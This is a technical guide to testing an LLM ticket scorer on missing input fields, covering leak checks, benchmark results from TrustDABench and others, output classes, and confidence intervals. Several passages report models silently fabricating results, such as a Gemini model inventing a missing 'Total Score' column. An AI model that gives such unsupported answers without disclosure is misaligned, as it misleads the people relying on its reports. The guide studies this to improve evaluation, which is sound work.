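Deleting a field does not remove its information if the remaining input still reveals it. This happens often in ordinary writing because people repeat important facts. For *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) built a test by deleting facts from clinical notes. Of the 1,791 facts in the notes, 574 (32%) appeared in more than one place. Among critical facts that a note-taker could plausibly get wrong, the share was 51.6%. They made 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact, and a panel of models from different developers confirmed only 71 as successful. Most of the others failed because the fact was still there or because the note no longer read naturally.

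A six-field ticket is shorter than a clinical note, but a customer who writes a long message and then rings about the same problem will repeat a lot. The tester can check for this in three ways:

- **Search the text.** Ordinary code can look in the remaining fields for names, numbers, dates and unusual words from the removed one. For the payroll ticket these include "payroll", "200" and "five o'clock". The word "export" does appear in the message, so the topic leaks but the deadline doesn't.
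- **Ask about each fact.** The tester lists the facts in the transcript that affect the score and asks a model, for each one, whether the rest of the ticket states it.
- **Try to recover the content.** A person or model that has never seen the complete ticket tries to work out what the removed field contained, quoting the words that support each conclusion. A correct answer with no supporting words means that the content is guessable, not that it leaked.

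The wording of the second check matters. Fox and colleagues gave models the transcript of a consultation and a note about it, and measured how often the models scored a flawed note below a correct version of the same note. Chance would give 50%. Across eight ways of asking, the models scored the flawed note lower 79% to 94% of the time when the flaw was something added or altered, but only 50% to 63% of the time when it was an omission. Changing the wording, asking eight times and optimising the prompt automatically did not produce a usable detector.

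Listing the facts in the transcript first and then checking the note for each one helped, but this method still missed most of the omissions. One version flagged 24.6% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the correct notes. Another flagged 36.9% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the correct ones.

Unlike these detectors, the tester knows what is missing and can ask the model a specific question, such as "Does this ticket say that staff will go unpaid after five o'clock?" A general question like "Is any information missing from this ticket?" doesn't tell the model what to look for. The omissions that both of Fox and colleagues' methods failed on were those where the fact was still stated in a second place, and a leak check is meant to find that second statement.

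Tickets that leak don't have to be thrown away. Fox and colleagues kept three levels of removal: the fact is gone, a fragment of it remains, or a full restatement remains. They warn that a test containing only complete removals is unrepresentative of real notes. The same levels work for tickets without a transcript:

| What the message says | What is left | Expected urgency |
|---|---|---|
| "Please call me back." | Nothing about the deadline | Null, refer to a person |
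| "It's about payroll and it can't wait." | A fragment | High score or referral |
| "200 people won't be paid if this isn't fixed by five." | The whole fact | 9 |

The tester needs to decide how to treat the second row before the test, because the message includes a claim of urgency but no reason for it. The third row helps check for over-abstention. Its message is enough to score the ticket, so a scorer that abstains because the transcript is null is making a mistake.

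The rest of the pipeline can also leak the removed information. The prompt may contain a worked example based on the same ticket, a cache may return the score from the complete run, or the scorer may have a tool that can fetch the transcript again. In a test on graphs of linked facts, *MissDiag* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) hid the names of any items that had lost all their facts, because a bare list of names could have given away the answer. With public facts, unlike a private phone call, the model may also remember the information from training, and deleting it from the input can't undo that.

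### Removing pairs and larger amounts

Removing one field at a time can miss a field's importance when another field contains the same information. If both the message and the transcript state the payroll deadline, the urgency score stays at 9 when only one of them is removed. A tester who tried only single removals might conclude that neither field matters. Removing both leaves the scorer with nothing to support a 9.

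Removing fields in pairs also simulates faults that affect several fields at once. If the account type and the number of earlier contacts come from the same database, a timeout will remove both. A tester with little time should begin with pairs whose fields can substitute for each other and pairs that a single fault could remove.

A field can also be partly missing. A call may drop halfway, or a program may cut a long transcript to fit a limit. The tester can keep the first three quarters of each transcript, then the first half, then the first quarter, and see where the score changes. A separate run that keeps only the last part is also useful, because a customer may not mention the deadline until the end.

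Wang and colleagues tested how much the kind and the amount of missing evidence matter. Each of their questions came with a small graph of facts, in which each fact links two items, such as a person and a birthplace. They removed facts in four ways:

- at random
- facts around the item named in the question, leaving alone any that touch the answer
- the most common types of fact first
- facts next to the answer

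They removed 10%, 30% or 50% of the facts, always taking out at least one and leaving at least one, as far as the graph allowed. For six ticket fields, those percentages would round to one, two and three.

The main comparison covered 13 systems and 1,050 questions at the 30% level. Removing facts next to the answer hurt every system most, lowering F1 by 10.3 to 21.3 points. Random removal lowered F1 by 1.9 to 12.1 points. Removing facts around the item in the question lowered it by at most 4.2 points and sometimes raised it. One older, specially trained system gained 24.1 points, possibly because it had fewer distracting facts to choose from.

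Wang and colleagues also compared the three levels of removal for two of the language models. Removing facts next to the answer was the most harmful at all three levels, and its effect grew fastest as the amount removed increased. Removing facts around the item in the question made little difference, even at 50%.

The results also support testing pairs. When the facts next to the answer were missing, four language models lost an average of 26.7 points on the smallest graphs and 7.4 points on the largest. A larger graph is more likely to contain another route to the answer. For a ticket, removing fields at random will therefore understate the worst case, and the transcript matters most when the rest of the ticket contains little information.

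These figures need care, partly because the language models were small, with 7 to 14 billion parameters. More importantly, Wang and colleagues kept the original answer as the correct one after removing the evidence. If the remaining facts no longer establish the answer, the best reply is to say so, but that reply scores as badly as an invented answer. A large drop in score may therefore mean that the system handled the missing evidence well. The method can show which evidence a system depends on, but not whether the system responds properly when that evidence is gone.

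### Counting the runs

Testing six fields in four forms each gives 24 variants of each ticket. Testing the 6 × 5 / 2 = 15 possible pairs of fields in one form each adds 15 more, and a complete-input control brings the total to 40. With 200 tickets and three repeats, the test needs 40 × 200 × 3 = 24,000 calls to the model.

This is already a small selection. If each of the six fields could be present or missing in any of the four forms, each ticket would have 5⁶ = 15,625 variants.

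The tester can reduce the 24,000 calls without changing anything important. If two forms produce the same prompt, only one needs to be tested. Tickets with no call transcript can be skipped when testing the removal of that field. Testing in two stages avoids even more calls. The tester first checks every field quickly, then tests the ones that matter in more detail.

| Stage | Variants | Tickets | Repeats | Calls |
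|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening: complete-input control | 1 | 200 | 3 | 600 |
| Screening: each field set to null | 6 | 200 | 1 | 1,200 |
| Follow-up: two fields in four forms, and three pairs | 11 | 50 | 3 | 1,650 |
| **Total** | | | | **3,450** |

This is about a seventh of the full test. The three control runs show how much the score varies when nothing is missing, so the tester can distinguish the effect of the removal from ordinary variation. The follow-up also repeats the null form, because a single change in a ticket's score during screening may be due to chance.

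The smaller test, however, leaves out 12 pairs and tries four of the fields in only one form. It also uses fewer tickets, which widens the confidence intervals and makes rare cases easier to miss. If a field decides the outcome on 2% of tickets, a random sample of 200 will almost certainly include some of them, but a random sample of 50 will include none about 36% of the time. The tester should therefore choose 50 follow-up tickets whose score depends on the field, instead of sampling at random. The tester shouldn't report the failure rate on these tickets as an estimate of the rate across all tickets.

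### TrustDABench: removing evidence from spreadsheets

TrustDABench, by Shi and colleagues, applies much of this procedure on a large scale. Its 2,340 test cases come from two existing sets of questions about spreadsheets and data files. Every case starts as a question that is answerable from the files. An edit then either makes the question unanswerable, so the model should refuse or ask for clarification, or changes the files but not the correct answer.

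Shi and colleagues describe the difference using the steps between a question and its answer. For step *k*, *F*ₖ is 1 if the data for that step are sufficient and consistent, and 0 otherwise. *R*ₖ is 1 if the model can carry out the step, and 0 otherwise. The model can reach a supported answer only if

*F*₁*R*₁ × *F*₂*R*₂ × … × *F*ₖ*R*ₖ = 1.

The first kind of edit sets at least one *F* to 0, so no model can produce a supported answer. The second kind leaves every *F* at 1 and tests whether the model's *R* values also stay at 1.

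Seven kinds of edit make a question unanswerable:

| Edit | What it does | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Missing field | Deletes a necessary column, or makes the question depend on a column that doesn't exist | 396 |
| Missing data | Blanks the cells that the answer depends on | 282 |
| Conflicting headers | Gives two different columns the same name | 208 |
| Conflicting evidence | Adds a second, incompatible value for the same fact | 148 |
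| Missing data for a later step | Lets the calculation begin but not finish | 121 |
| Missing file | Withholds one of several necessary files | 32 |
| Missing structure | Removes sheet names or headings that give the values their meaning | 18 |

Another 12 kinds of change preserve the answer. Nine present the same data differently: they shuffle the rows, shuffle the columns, rename a column with an exact synonym, write values in another format, convert units, switch a table between wide and long layouts, split one table into several linked ones, rearrange the headings, or move data between sheets. The other three add a misleading column, a group of irrelevant columns, or rows clearly marked as not being real observations, such as totals.

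A test of missing data needs both deletions and answer-preserving edits. A model that refused whenever a file looked unusual would do well on the deletions, and only the answer-preserving edits would show that it refuses too often. The same fault can be of either kind, depending on the pipeline. For example, renaming the account type field to "plan" keeps the information if the scorer receives the whole record, but loses it if the code passes on only the fields it recognises.

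Shi and colleagues built the cases in three steps. First, a model read a summary of each file and chose edits that would suit the question. Next, a second model inspected the files, made the smallest edit that would work and recorded the change. Last, ordinary code checked that the edit was present and hadn't altered anything else, and a third model checked whether the question was still answerable. For deletions, this included a leak check, a search for another reliable route to the answer. A panel of ten experts then reviewed the cases and kept about 86% of them.

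The leak check is weaker than the paper's description suggests. The paper describes the third model as working without the records of the earlier steps, but this is true only of the answer-preserving cases. For the unanswerable cases, the prompt in the appendix includes the selection plan, a summary of the edit and the expected refusal. The experts also saw the full history of each case. A checker who knows that the answer should be "unanswerable" may look less carefully for a way to answer, so a tester copying this method should hide that information from at least one checker.

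### How eight models responded

Each model could run code to inspect the files, and another model then marked its final reply to each unanswerable question. A full refusal, worth 1 point, had to decline or ask for clarification, give the right reason and offer no concrete result. A partial refusal, worth 0.5, recognised the problem but still gave a vague, speculative or substitute answer. Any other reply scored 0. The refusal score is the average of these points, as a percentage.

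GPT-5.5 had the highest average score of the eight models, 24.21%. On the first set of questions, it refused fully in 12.99% of cases and partially in 20.46%. Counting each partial refusal as half gives a score of 23.22%. It scored 25.19% on the second set. Qwen3.7-Max came second with 14.92%, and Qwen3.6 27B came last with 6.04%.

The overall scores combine cases where information is missing with cases where pieces of evidence conflict. Across all models, the refusal score was 16.49% for missing information and 0.46% for conflicting evidence. A conflict is hard to notice because every field has a value and the calculation runs normally. In one case, Claude Sonnet 5 found two records for the same product and batch, with quantities of 43 and 25, and added the two quantities.

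Conflicts account for 356 of the 1,205 unanswerable cases, and no model scored above 1.54% on them. Without them, GPT-5.5's score on missing information works out to about 34%, which is fairer for a test of missing fields but still low.

On the first set of questions, 74.8% of the answers without a valid refusal were silent failures, in which the model gave an unsupported result without mentioning a problem. In other cases, it identified the problem but continued anyway, ran out of steps, or returned nothing usable.

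Shi and colleagues write that warning the models about possible faults in the data raised the refusal score significantly, especially for stronger models, but that the score remained low. They give no figures for the improvement, so it is unclear how much a good prompt would help, or whether the warning also made models refuse questions they could answer. The headline scores are for models that did not receive the warning, so a scorer whose instructions explain when to return null might do considerably better.

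The answer-preserving edits produced a different ranking. Shi and colleagues measured how often each model failed after an edit on questions it had previously answered correctly. Claude Sonnet 5 was the most stable, failing in 9.10% of cases on average, compared with 13.23% for GPT-5.5. Adding rows marked as not being real observations caused the highest failure rate for every model. A model that is relatively good at refusing unanswerable questions is therefore not necessarily the best at handling unusual but complete data.

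### The deleted "Total Score" column

One published case shows how a model can detect missing data and still make up an answer. A spreadsheet of performance ratings for outsourced staff originally had a "Total Score" column with 619 values. The edit deleted that column and left four others, "Dimension Score 1" to "Dimension Score 4". The task was to calculate the average total score and the percentages of high and low performers.

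A Gemini Pro model searched for the total score, found it missing, and created one by averaging the four dimension scores. It used an average because the range for high performance ended at 5, as did the scale for each dimension. It reported an average of 3.16, with 16.16% high performers and 38.77% low performers.

Matching scales don't show how the company calculates a total. It might give the dimensions different weights, or use a manager's separate judgement. The right response was to report that the column was missing and ask for it or the formula.

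Another case from the same benchmark shows how wrong the answer was. It used the same spreadsheet with the total score still present, but gave one of the dimension columns the same name as the total score column. Depending on which column is the real total, the correct average is 3.93 or 3.96, and the correct share of high performers is 58.48% or 69.79%. The invented column therefore understated that share by at least 42 percentage points.

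Only the tester can check whether the four related columns that remained reveal the total. Before deleting the total column, the tester can compare it with the plain average of the other four. In this case, the two clearly differed. If they had matched in every row, the model's assumption would have produced the right numbers, and the case would have been a poor test for invented data.

### How much credit a disclosed substitute deserves

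Suppose the model had written: "The total score is missing. Using the average of the four dimension scores instead, the result is 3.16." This would earn half a point under Shi and colleagues' rules. That seems reasonable if the reader is a careful person, who could reject the substitute or supply the real formula, but generous if a program copies 3.16 into a report and discards the sentence before it.

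In other cases, half a point may be too little. One question asked for the average transaction amount across 21 suppliers, and the edit blanked the amount for one of them. The model averaged the other 20 without saying so, which Shi and colleagues reasonably treat as a failure. But if the model had written "average of the 20 suppliers with a recorded amount", many analysts would consider the answer complete and honest. The scoring rule would still give it half a point, the same as for the invented total score.

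The rule can also penalize graceful degradation. In a third case, the question asked for the five best-selling vehicle brands and their battery brands, after an edit had deleted the battery manufacturers. According to the paper, the model should have listed the vehicles and explained that it couldn't identify the battery brands. But an answer that contains a concrete result can't count as a full refusal, so a strict marker could give this recommended answer only half a point.

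The amount of credit given for a partial refusal has a large effect on the scores. The table shows the averages recalculated from the published rates of full and partial refusal, with no credit, half credit and full credit for partial refusals.

| Model | No credit | Half credit | Full credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 16.5% | 24.2% | 31.9% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 11.5% | 14.9% | 18.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8.9% | 13.6% | 18.3% |
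| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 8.2% | 12.2% | 16.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 5.1% | 9.1% | 13.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6.2% | 7.5% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.6% | 7.0% | 9.3% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 3.7% | 6.0% | 8.4% |

GPT-5.5 leads under all three rules, and no model reaches a third even when partial refusals earn full credit. The main finding, that these models usually answer when they shouldn't, doesn't depend on giving partial refusals half a point, but some of the ranking below the top four does. For example, Qwen3-30B-A3B is ahead of GLM-5.2 if partial refusals earn nothing and behind it if they earn half.

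A fixed half point is unnecessary for the ticket scorer because the company has written down the expected behaviour. If the account type is missing, the rule requires scoring the ticket as a standard account and reporting the assumption, so a response that does this should earn full credit. If the transcript is missing and the message only asks for a call back, the rule requires a null and a referral, so an urgency of 5 "assuming a routine query" should earn no credit.

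## Classifying the outputs and calculating failure rates

After the runs, the tester classifies each output according to the written rule and counts the outputs in each class. Most mistakes happen before the counting, when a tester treats "N/A" as an answer or discards outputs that no program could parse.

Four questions are enough to put every output field into one of six classes:

1. Can the receiving program read the output, and does the output satisfy the schema? If not, it is a **format violation**, and the other questions don't apply.
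2. Does the field contain a value? If it does, go to question 3. If it is blank in any of the ways described below, go to question 4.
3. Does the remaining input support the value, or does the written rule allow it? If so, it is a **supported value**. If not, it is a **fabrication**.
4. Does the remaining input support a value that the output doesn't give? If not, the blank is an **abstention**. If so, it is an **over-abstention** when the output indicates that the answer cannot be determined, and an **omission** when the output just leaves the value out.

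The table applies these questions to the payroll ticket without its transcript. In the first three rows, the customer's message includes the deadline, and in the others it contains only a request for a call back.

| Message | Urgency | Reason | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the deadline | 9 | "200 staff unpaid after 5 p.m." | Supported value |
| States the deadline | null | "Call transcript missing." | Over-abstention |
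| States the deadline | 9 | "" | Omission, in the reason |
| Asks for a call back | null | "Call transcript missing." | Abstention |
| Asks for a call back | 7 | "Customer was angry on the phone." | Fabrication |
| Asks for a call back | – | A sentence saying there is no transcript, and no JSON | Format violation |

The second and fourth outputs are identical, so nobody can classify an output without looking at the input that remained.

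An output with several fields takes the class of its worst field. If the urgency is null but the sentiment is "negative", and nothing in the ticket supports "negative", the output is a fabrication. A disclosed assumption counts as supported when the written rule allows it. A value that contradicts the input is unsupported, so it also counts as a fabrication, but the tester should tag it as a misreading because better handling of missing data won't fix a scorer that misreads the data it has.

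### Different ways to write nothing

A model that declines to give a sentiment may write null, leave out the key, return an empty string, write "N/A", or write "cannot be determined from the ticket". A test that only checks whether the sentiment is null will count the last three as fabricated values. Two models that decline equally often can then get very different fabrication rates because one usually writes null and the other usually writes "N/A". The tester should convert all five to "no value" before answering question 2, but keep the original output for question 1. If the receiving program stores "N/A" as text, or rejects it because the schema lists only three sentiments, the tester should record that.

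Kazemi, Saad and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Layer Reference-Free Completeness Framework for Retrieval Tuning in ESG KPI Extraction*, published a set of rules for this. They used a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to extract environmental, social and governance (ESG) figures from 300 European company reports. It answered 29 questions about each report under 16 settings that varied how much of the report it saw. Their code counts a response as null if any of these is true:

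- It starts with "ERROR:", which the pipeline inserts when a service fails.
- It is empty, or consists only of "na", "n/a", "null", "none" or "nan" in any mix of capitals.
- It is a JSON object in which every text value is one of those words and no number appears outside quotation marks.
- It matches one of 20 patterns for refusals, such as "not specified" or "unable to determine".
- It has the wrong shape, meaning no digit where the question asks for a number, or no word such as "yes", "no", "true" or "false" where the question needs one.

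With the least text from each report, 51.3% of the responses were null under these rules. Of all responses, 19.9% were empty or a bare "N/A", 20.5% were JSON objects full of "N/A", 9.5% had the wrong shape, and 1.3% were refusals in prose. A detector that checked only for blanks and "N/A" would have missed about three fifths of the nulls.

This single null rate is too coarse for a test of missing data because it combines cases where the model declines to answer with server failures. Kazemi and colleagues also sort the nulls into seven categories, which fit the six classes better. Blanks, JSON objects full of "N/A" and refusals are abstentions, over-abstentions or omissions, depending on the input. Responses with the wrong structure are format violations. Service errors belong in a separate count of crashes, since the model may never have received the ticket.

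The detectors also make mistakes. In a sample of 200 responses classified as null, fewer than 2% were real answers that contained a refusal phrase, such as a total of 1,000 employees followed by a note that one region's figures were "not specified". About 10% of the responses classified as having the wrong shape were legitimate prose. Error rates could be much higher on support tickets. For example, "Payroll export not available, staff unpaid after 5 p.m." is a good reason for a high urgency score, but it matches the refusal pattern "not available". The tester should apply the patterns to the urgency and sentiment fields, which shouldn't contain sentences anyway, but not to the free-text reason.

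"None" can mean that the model found no answer or that the answer is zero. The number 0 and the truth value false always count as values, although a careless check in code often treats them as blanks.

A field that isn't null may still be wrong. Kazemi and colleagues had three other models check 30 of the non-null answers against the reports. At least two of the models agreed on 25 answers, judging 10 incorrect, 3 partly correct, 6 correct and 6 impossible to verify from the selected passages. The sample is small and no person checked the verdicts, but it is enough to show that a high rate of filled fields is not evidence that fabrication is rare.

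### Two benchmarks called ExtractBench

Converting missing keys and nulls to the same value loses a distinction that some testers want to keep. Two unrelated 2026 benchmarks with the same name, both for extracting data from documents into JSON, treat this differently.

Two papers from 2026 share the name *ExtractBench* but treat missing keys differently. The February paper, from Contextual AI (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes three states of a field: present, null and missing. If the correct record has a value and the output lacks the key, the error is an omission. If the correct record has null and the output has a value, the error is a hallucination. The July paper, from LlamaIndex (Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues, 2026), scores a missing key exactly like a null. Both count as correct if the document contains no value and as a miss if it does.

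Suppose a form asks for four facts about a ticket, and the output contains only two of the keys.

| Field | Correct record | Output | February rule | July rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account type | "business" | "business" | Match | Correct |
| Product version | "4.2" | Key missing | Omission | Miss |
| Call sentiment | null | "negative" | Hallucination | Miss |
| Callback number | null | Key missing | Missing, not null | Correct |

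Under the July rule, two of the four fields are correct. Precision, recall and F1 are all 50%, and they would still be 50% if the model had written null for both missing keys. These scores don't distinguish the lost product version from the invented sentiment, but the February rule does. It also classifies the callback number as a missing key where the correct record has null. The tester must decide whether to accept that, and half the fields are correct if it is accepted, or a quarter if it isn't.

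The distinction between null and a missing key matters when the receiving program handles them differently. In many systems that update a database, null erases the old value and a missing key leaves it in place. If last week's sentiment was "positive", leaving out the key keeps "positive" on a ticket about unpaid staff. The distinction also helps with diagnosis, because a null suggests that the model considered the field and a missing key doesn't show whether it did. Price, Miller and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *HUGO-CS* when they used a model to extract 144 facts per experiment from papers on cold spraying, a way of building up metal from powder. A missing key could mean that the paper didn't report the fact or that the model had overlooked it, so they sent most such papers to people for relabelling.

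When the software enforces a schema that requires every field, a valid output can't have missing keys, so the two rules give the same result. The results are also the same in practice if the receiving program treats a missing key as null.

Whether a correct blank earns credit has a larger effect on the score. If 80 of 100 fields should be blank and correct blanks earn full credit, a system that never returns anything scores 80%. In a sample of papers that they relabelled by hand, Price and colleagues found 94.55% accuracy over all fields, but 84.95% precision and 79.07% recall on the fields that weren't empty. A test of missing inputs should therefore report results for fields that have a correct value separately from results for fields that should be blank.

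### The rates for 200 tickets

Suppose the tester removes the transcript from 200 tickets whose messages contain only a callback request. The correct output is null for both urgency and sentiment, which the schema permits. The scorer fabricates values on 130 tickets, abstains on 48 and returns unparseable output on 22.

| Class | Outputs | Share of all 200 | Share of the 178 readable outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
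| Fabrication | 130 | 65% | 73% |
| Abstention | 48 | 24% | 27% |
| Format violation | 22 | 11% | – |

The last column shows the rates when the tester drops the unparseable outputs. The fabrication rate rises by 8 percentage points, although the scorer hasn't fabricated any more answers. The abstention rate rises too, and the 22 tickets that got no score disappear from the results. A second scorer might also fabricate on 130 tickets but abstain properly on the other 70. Both scorers would then fabricate an answer for 65% of tickets, but dropping the unparseable outputs would make the first one appear worse, at 73%. The 73% is a valid fabrication rate for parseable outputs only, and the tester should label it that way.

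Dropping unreadable outputs can bias the results more when those outputs come from harder cases. Ferguson and colleagues ran six models on 35 documents and got valid output in 107 of 210 attempts. The models got 72.9% of fields right in the valid outputs, but only 4.6% across all attempts when invalid outputs counted as failures. Much of that gap comes from one type of financial report with 369 fields, for which no model produced valid output. Without those reports, the 4.6% rises to 28.0%. Ferguson and colleagues warn that the valid outputs came mostly from easier cases, so fixing the format of the invalid ones would not raise their accuracy to 72.9%. Price and colleagues likewise found that unparseable outputs were most frequent among the longest responses. Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem by giving a failed document a score of zero.

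The tester should still read the 22 outputs. If most of them are sentences explaining that there is no transcript, the model behaved sensibly and the company can fix the fault in the format. If they are broken JSON containing an invented sentiment, repairing the parser would let the fabrications through. If all 22 were like this, the fabrication rate would rise to 152 out of 200, or 76%.

These three rates would still favour a useless scorer that returned null for every ticket. Running the same tickets with their transcripts restored exposes it:

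| Scorer | Fabrication, no transcript | Abstention, no transcript | Format violation, no transcript | Over-abstention, complete ticket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The current one | 65% | 24% | 11% | 3% |
| One that always returns null | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The 3% is an invented figure for a scorer that abstains on 6 of the 200 complete tickets. The tester should publish all four rates, because a single score that combines them, such as the refusal score of Shi and colleagues, makes it harder to see which rate changed.

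The trade-off between the first and last columns occurs in real systems. *CroissantMiner* (Arda, Yavuz and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of extracting descriptions of datasets from research papers. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the whole paper and filled the form in one pass, it left 2.4% of the longer fields empty although the paper contained the information. Four systems that split the work into several steps left 10.9% to 14.8% empty. The system with the highest rate had strong safeguards against unsupported answers. Its prompt allowed an answer only if the paper discussed the topic explicitly, and a later step deleted long answers if it couldn't find their supporting quotation.

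### How certain the rates are

Another 200 tickets would give a slightly different fabrication rate. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. If many testers each drew their own sample and calculated an interval, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. The Wilson interval works well for shares. For an observed share *p* in *n* trials, with *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is

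centre = (*p* + *z*²/2*n*) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

half-width = *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²) / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

For 130 out of 200, the centre is 64.7% and the half-width 6.6 percentage points, so the interval runs from about 58% to 71%. In Python, the SciPy library gives the same result:

```python
from scipy.stats import binomtest
binomtest(130, 200).proportion_ci(confidence_level=0.95, method="wilson")
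```

Most textbooks give a simpler interval, *p* ± 1.96 √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Here it gives almost the same answer, 58% to 72%, but it fails on small tests and on rates near 0% or 100%. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated 80,000 small benchmarks with known true scores. With 100 questions, the textbook 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. Wilson intervals and a simple Bayesian method performed well even on the smallest tests.

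The textbook interval fails when the tester finds no failures. With *p* = 0, its width is zero, as if the test had proved that the scorer never fabricates. The tester can instead calculate which failure rates would make a result with no failures unlikely. If the true rate is *f*, the probability of no failures in 40 independent trials is (1 − *f*)⁴⁰. That probability is 13% when *f* is 5%, and it drops to 5% when *f* is 7.2%. Forty trials without a failure therefore rule out rates above about 7% with 95% confidence, and 300 rule out rates above about 1%. For *n* trials, the limit is approximately 3/*n*. The upper ends of the two-sided Wilson intervals are a little higher, at 8.8% and 1.3%.

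If a test of 40 tickets without transcripts is clean, meaning the scorer fabricated on none of them, it could still fabricate on about 70 of every 1,000 such tickets. After a clean test of 300, that figure falls to about 10. A company that can accept only one fabrication in 1,000 needs roughly 3,000 clean trials. The calculation also assumes that the tested tickets resemble the ones the scorer will process later.

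### The same ticket with and without a field

To measure the effect of removing a field, the tester should compare each ticket with itself. Suppose the scorer follows the written rule on 160 of 200 complete tickets, and on 150 when the account type is missing. The drop is 5 percentage points. If the tester treats the two results as coming from separate groups of tickets, the 95% interval for the drop runs from −3 to 13 points, so there may be no effect at all. The paired results contain more information:

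| | Right without account type | Wrong without account type |
|---|---|---|
| **Right on complete ticket** | 146 | 14 |
| **Wrong on complete ticket** | 4 | 36 |

Tickets vary in difficulty, so the pipeline gets most of them right both times or wrong both times. Pairing removes this variation from the comparison. For each ticket, the tester records a difference of 1, 0 or −1, then calculates the interval from the 200 differences. The interval now runs from about 1 to 9 points. McNemar's test, which Arda and colleagues used to compare systems, uses only the 18 tickets whose result changed. If the account type had no effect, changes in either direction would be equally likely, and a split at least as uneven as 14 to 4 would occur about 3% of the time. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends paired analysis whenever two models answer the same questions, and the same reasoning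 applies to one model given two versions of a record.

A tester who makes many such comparisons will find false effects. Six fields in four forms give 24 comparisons, and at a 5% threshold about one of them will look significant even if none of the fields matters. The Python library that *evalci* (2026) introduces applies Holm's procedure, a standard correction, to all the comparisons, not only those a user chooses to report. Running the whole analysis on two sets of complete-input runs is also worthwhile, because no real difference exists between them and an analysis that regularly finds one is faulty. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a check of this kind, which compares two samples from the same model.

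### Repeated runs of one ticket

A model may abstain on a ticket in one run and fabricate in the next, so the tester often runs each ticket several times. The 600 outputs from three runs of 200 tickets are not 600 independent trials. If the scorer behaves the same way on a ticket in every run, the repeats add no information about how it would behave on other tickets.

Miller separates the variation into two parts. One part comes from which tickets the tester happened to choose, and the other from the model's randomness on each ticket. If *V* is the variance between tickets, *E* is the average variance within a ticket, and the tester runs *n* tickets *K* times each, the variance of the overall rate is

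(*V* + *E*/*K*) / *n*.

Repeating each ticket more times reduces only the part of the standard error that comes from *E*, while adding tickets reduces the whole standard error. In Miller's example, where success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, *V* is 1/12 and *E* is 1/6. Running 600 tickets once then gives a standard error of 2.0 percentage points, and running 200 tickets three times each gives 2.6. To estimate a rate, the tester should therefore use the available runs on new tickets where possible. Repeats are useful for finding tickets on which the scorer fabricates only some of the time.

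If the tester treats the 600 outputs from 200 tickets as independent, the calculation gives 2.0 points instead of the correct 2.6. The simplest fix is to average the three results for each ticket and calculate the interval from the 200 averages. Another is the bootstrap, which draws many random samples from the results and measures how much the rate varies between them. The samples must consist of whole tickets with all their runs, and *evalci* has a function for this.

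The same applies to anything that makes outputs alike, such as several variants of one ticket or 30 tickets about one outage. Each group is a cluster, and the bootstrap should draw whole clusters. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the one that ignored the clusters. The correction can be just as large when a test finds no failures, so 300 outputs from 100 tickets may rule out only failure rates above 3%, not 1%. Bowyer and colleagues add that the usual correction for clusters is unreliable on small tests, and recommend a Bayesian model that includes the clusters.

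Temperature controls how random the model's choices are, and the tester should use the same temperature that the company will use in production. Miller advises against lowering it to make the repeats agree, because that changes the behaviour under test.

### When code is enough

The 200-ticket test doesn't need a judge for urgency and sentiment. The tester removed the transcript, knows that nothing else supports a value, and has a rule that requires null, so code can check whether each output parses, fits the schema and has null in both fields. Zhang and colleagues score an entire benchmark with code, which converts dates to one format, tidies spaces and then compares almost every value for exact equality. This scoring gives the same result every time, but it is rigid, so the text "1,000" doesn't match the number 1000.

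The free-text reason is harder to classify. The ticket supports "Fourth contact, customer wants a call back" but not "customer was angry on the phone", and no simple pattern separates the two. A person or a language model has to compare each claim with the remaining fields. This judge should receive the same ticket as the scorer, without the transcript. Otherwise, it may accept an invented claim that happens to match the transcript.

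A judge that must quote its evidence is easier to check. Kazemi and colleagues accepted a verdict only if it cited an existing passage and included a quotation that their code could find there. Of 135 verdicts, 114 passed. This works well for supported claims, but a judge that calls a claim fabricated has nothing in the ticket to quote. The tester can instead search the ticket for the claim's key words. Models had trouble with omissions in Fox and colleagues' tests, so a model is a more trustworthy judge of invented reasons than of missing ones.

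### Checking the judge against people

Arda and colleagues used code to score 10 short fields and a model, the judge, to rate 20 longer ones on a three-point scale. To choose the judge, they had six models rate 60 answers that people had already rated, in two halves of 30. They measured agreement with the human ratings by weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, and which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.900 on the first half and 0.743 on the second. They chose GLM-5, which scored 0.900 and 0.880. After they revised the instructions and corrected some of the reference answers, its agreement on the same 60 answers fell to 0.708, so a judge needs to be checked again whenever its instructions change.

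GLM-5 was then tested as a judge on 200 more answers, with extra difficult ones. Two people rated each answer independently, and a third settled their disagreements. The judge matched the final human rating in 71.5% of cases, about as often as the two people matched each other (72.0%). In 45 of the 57 cases where it differed from the final rating, the judge was more lenient. Errors that lean in one direction don't cancel out over a large test, so a lenient judge will report too few fabrications.

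The tester can correct for this with two numbers from a sample that people have labelled: the share of real fabrications that the judge flags, and the share of acceptable outputs that it flags by mistake. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses these true and false positive rates to test whether a model's failure rate exceeds a limit. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) combines a small set of human labels with a much larger set of judge labels to estimate the rate itself. In its simplest form, the correction is

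true rate = (flagged rate − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate).

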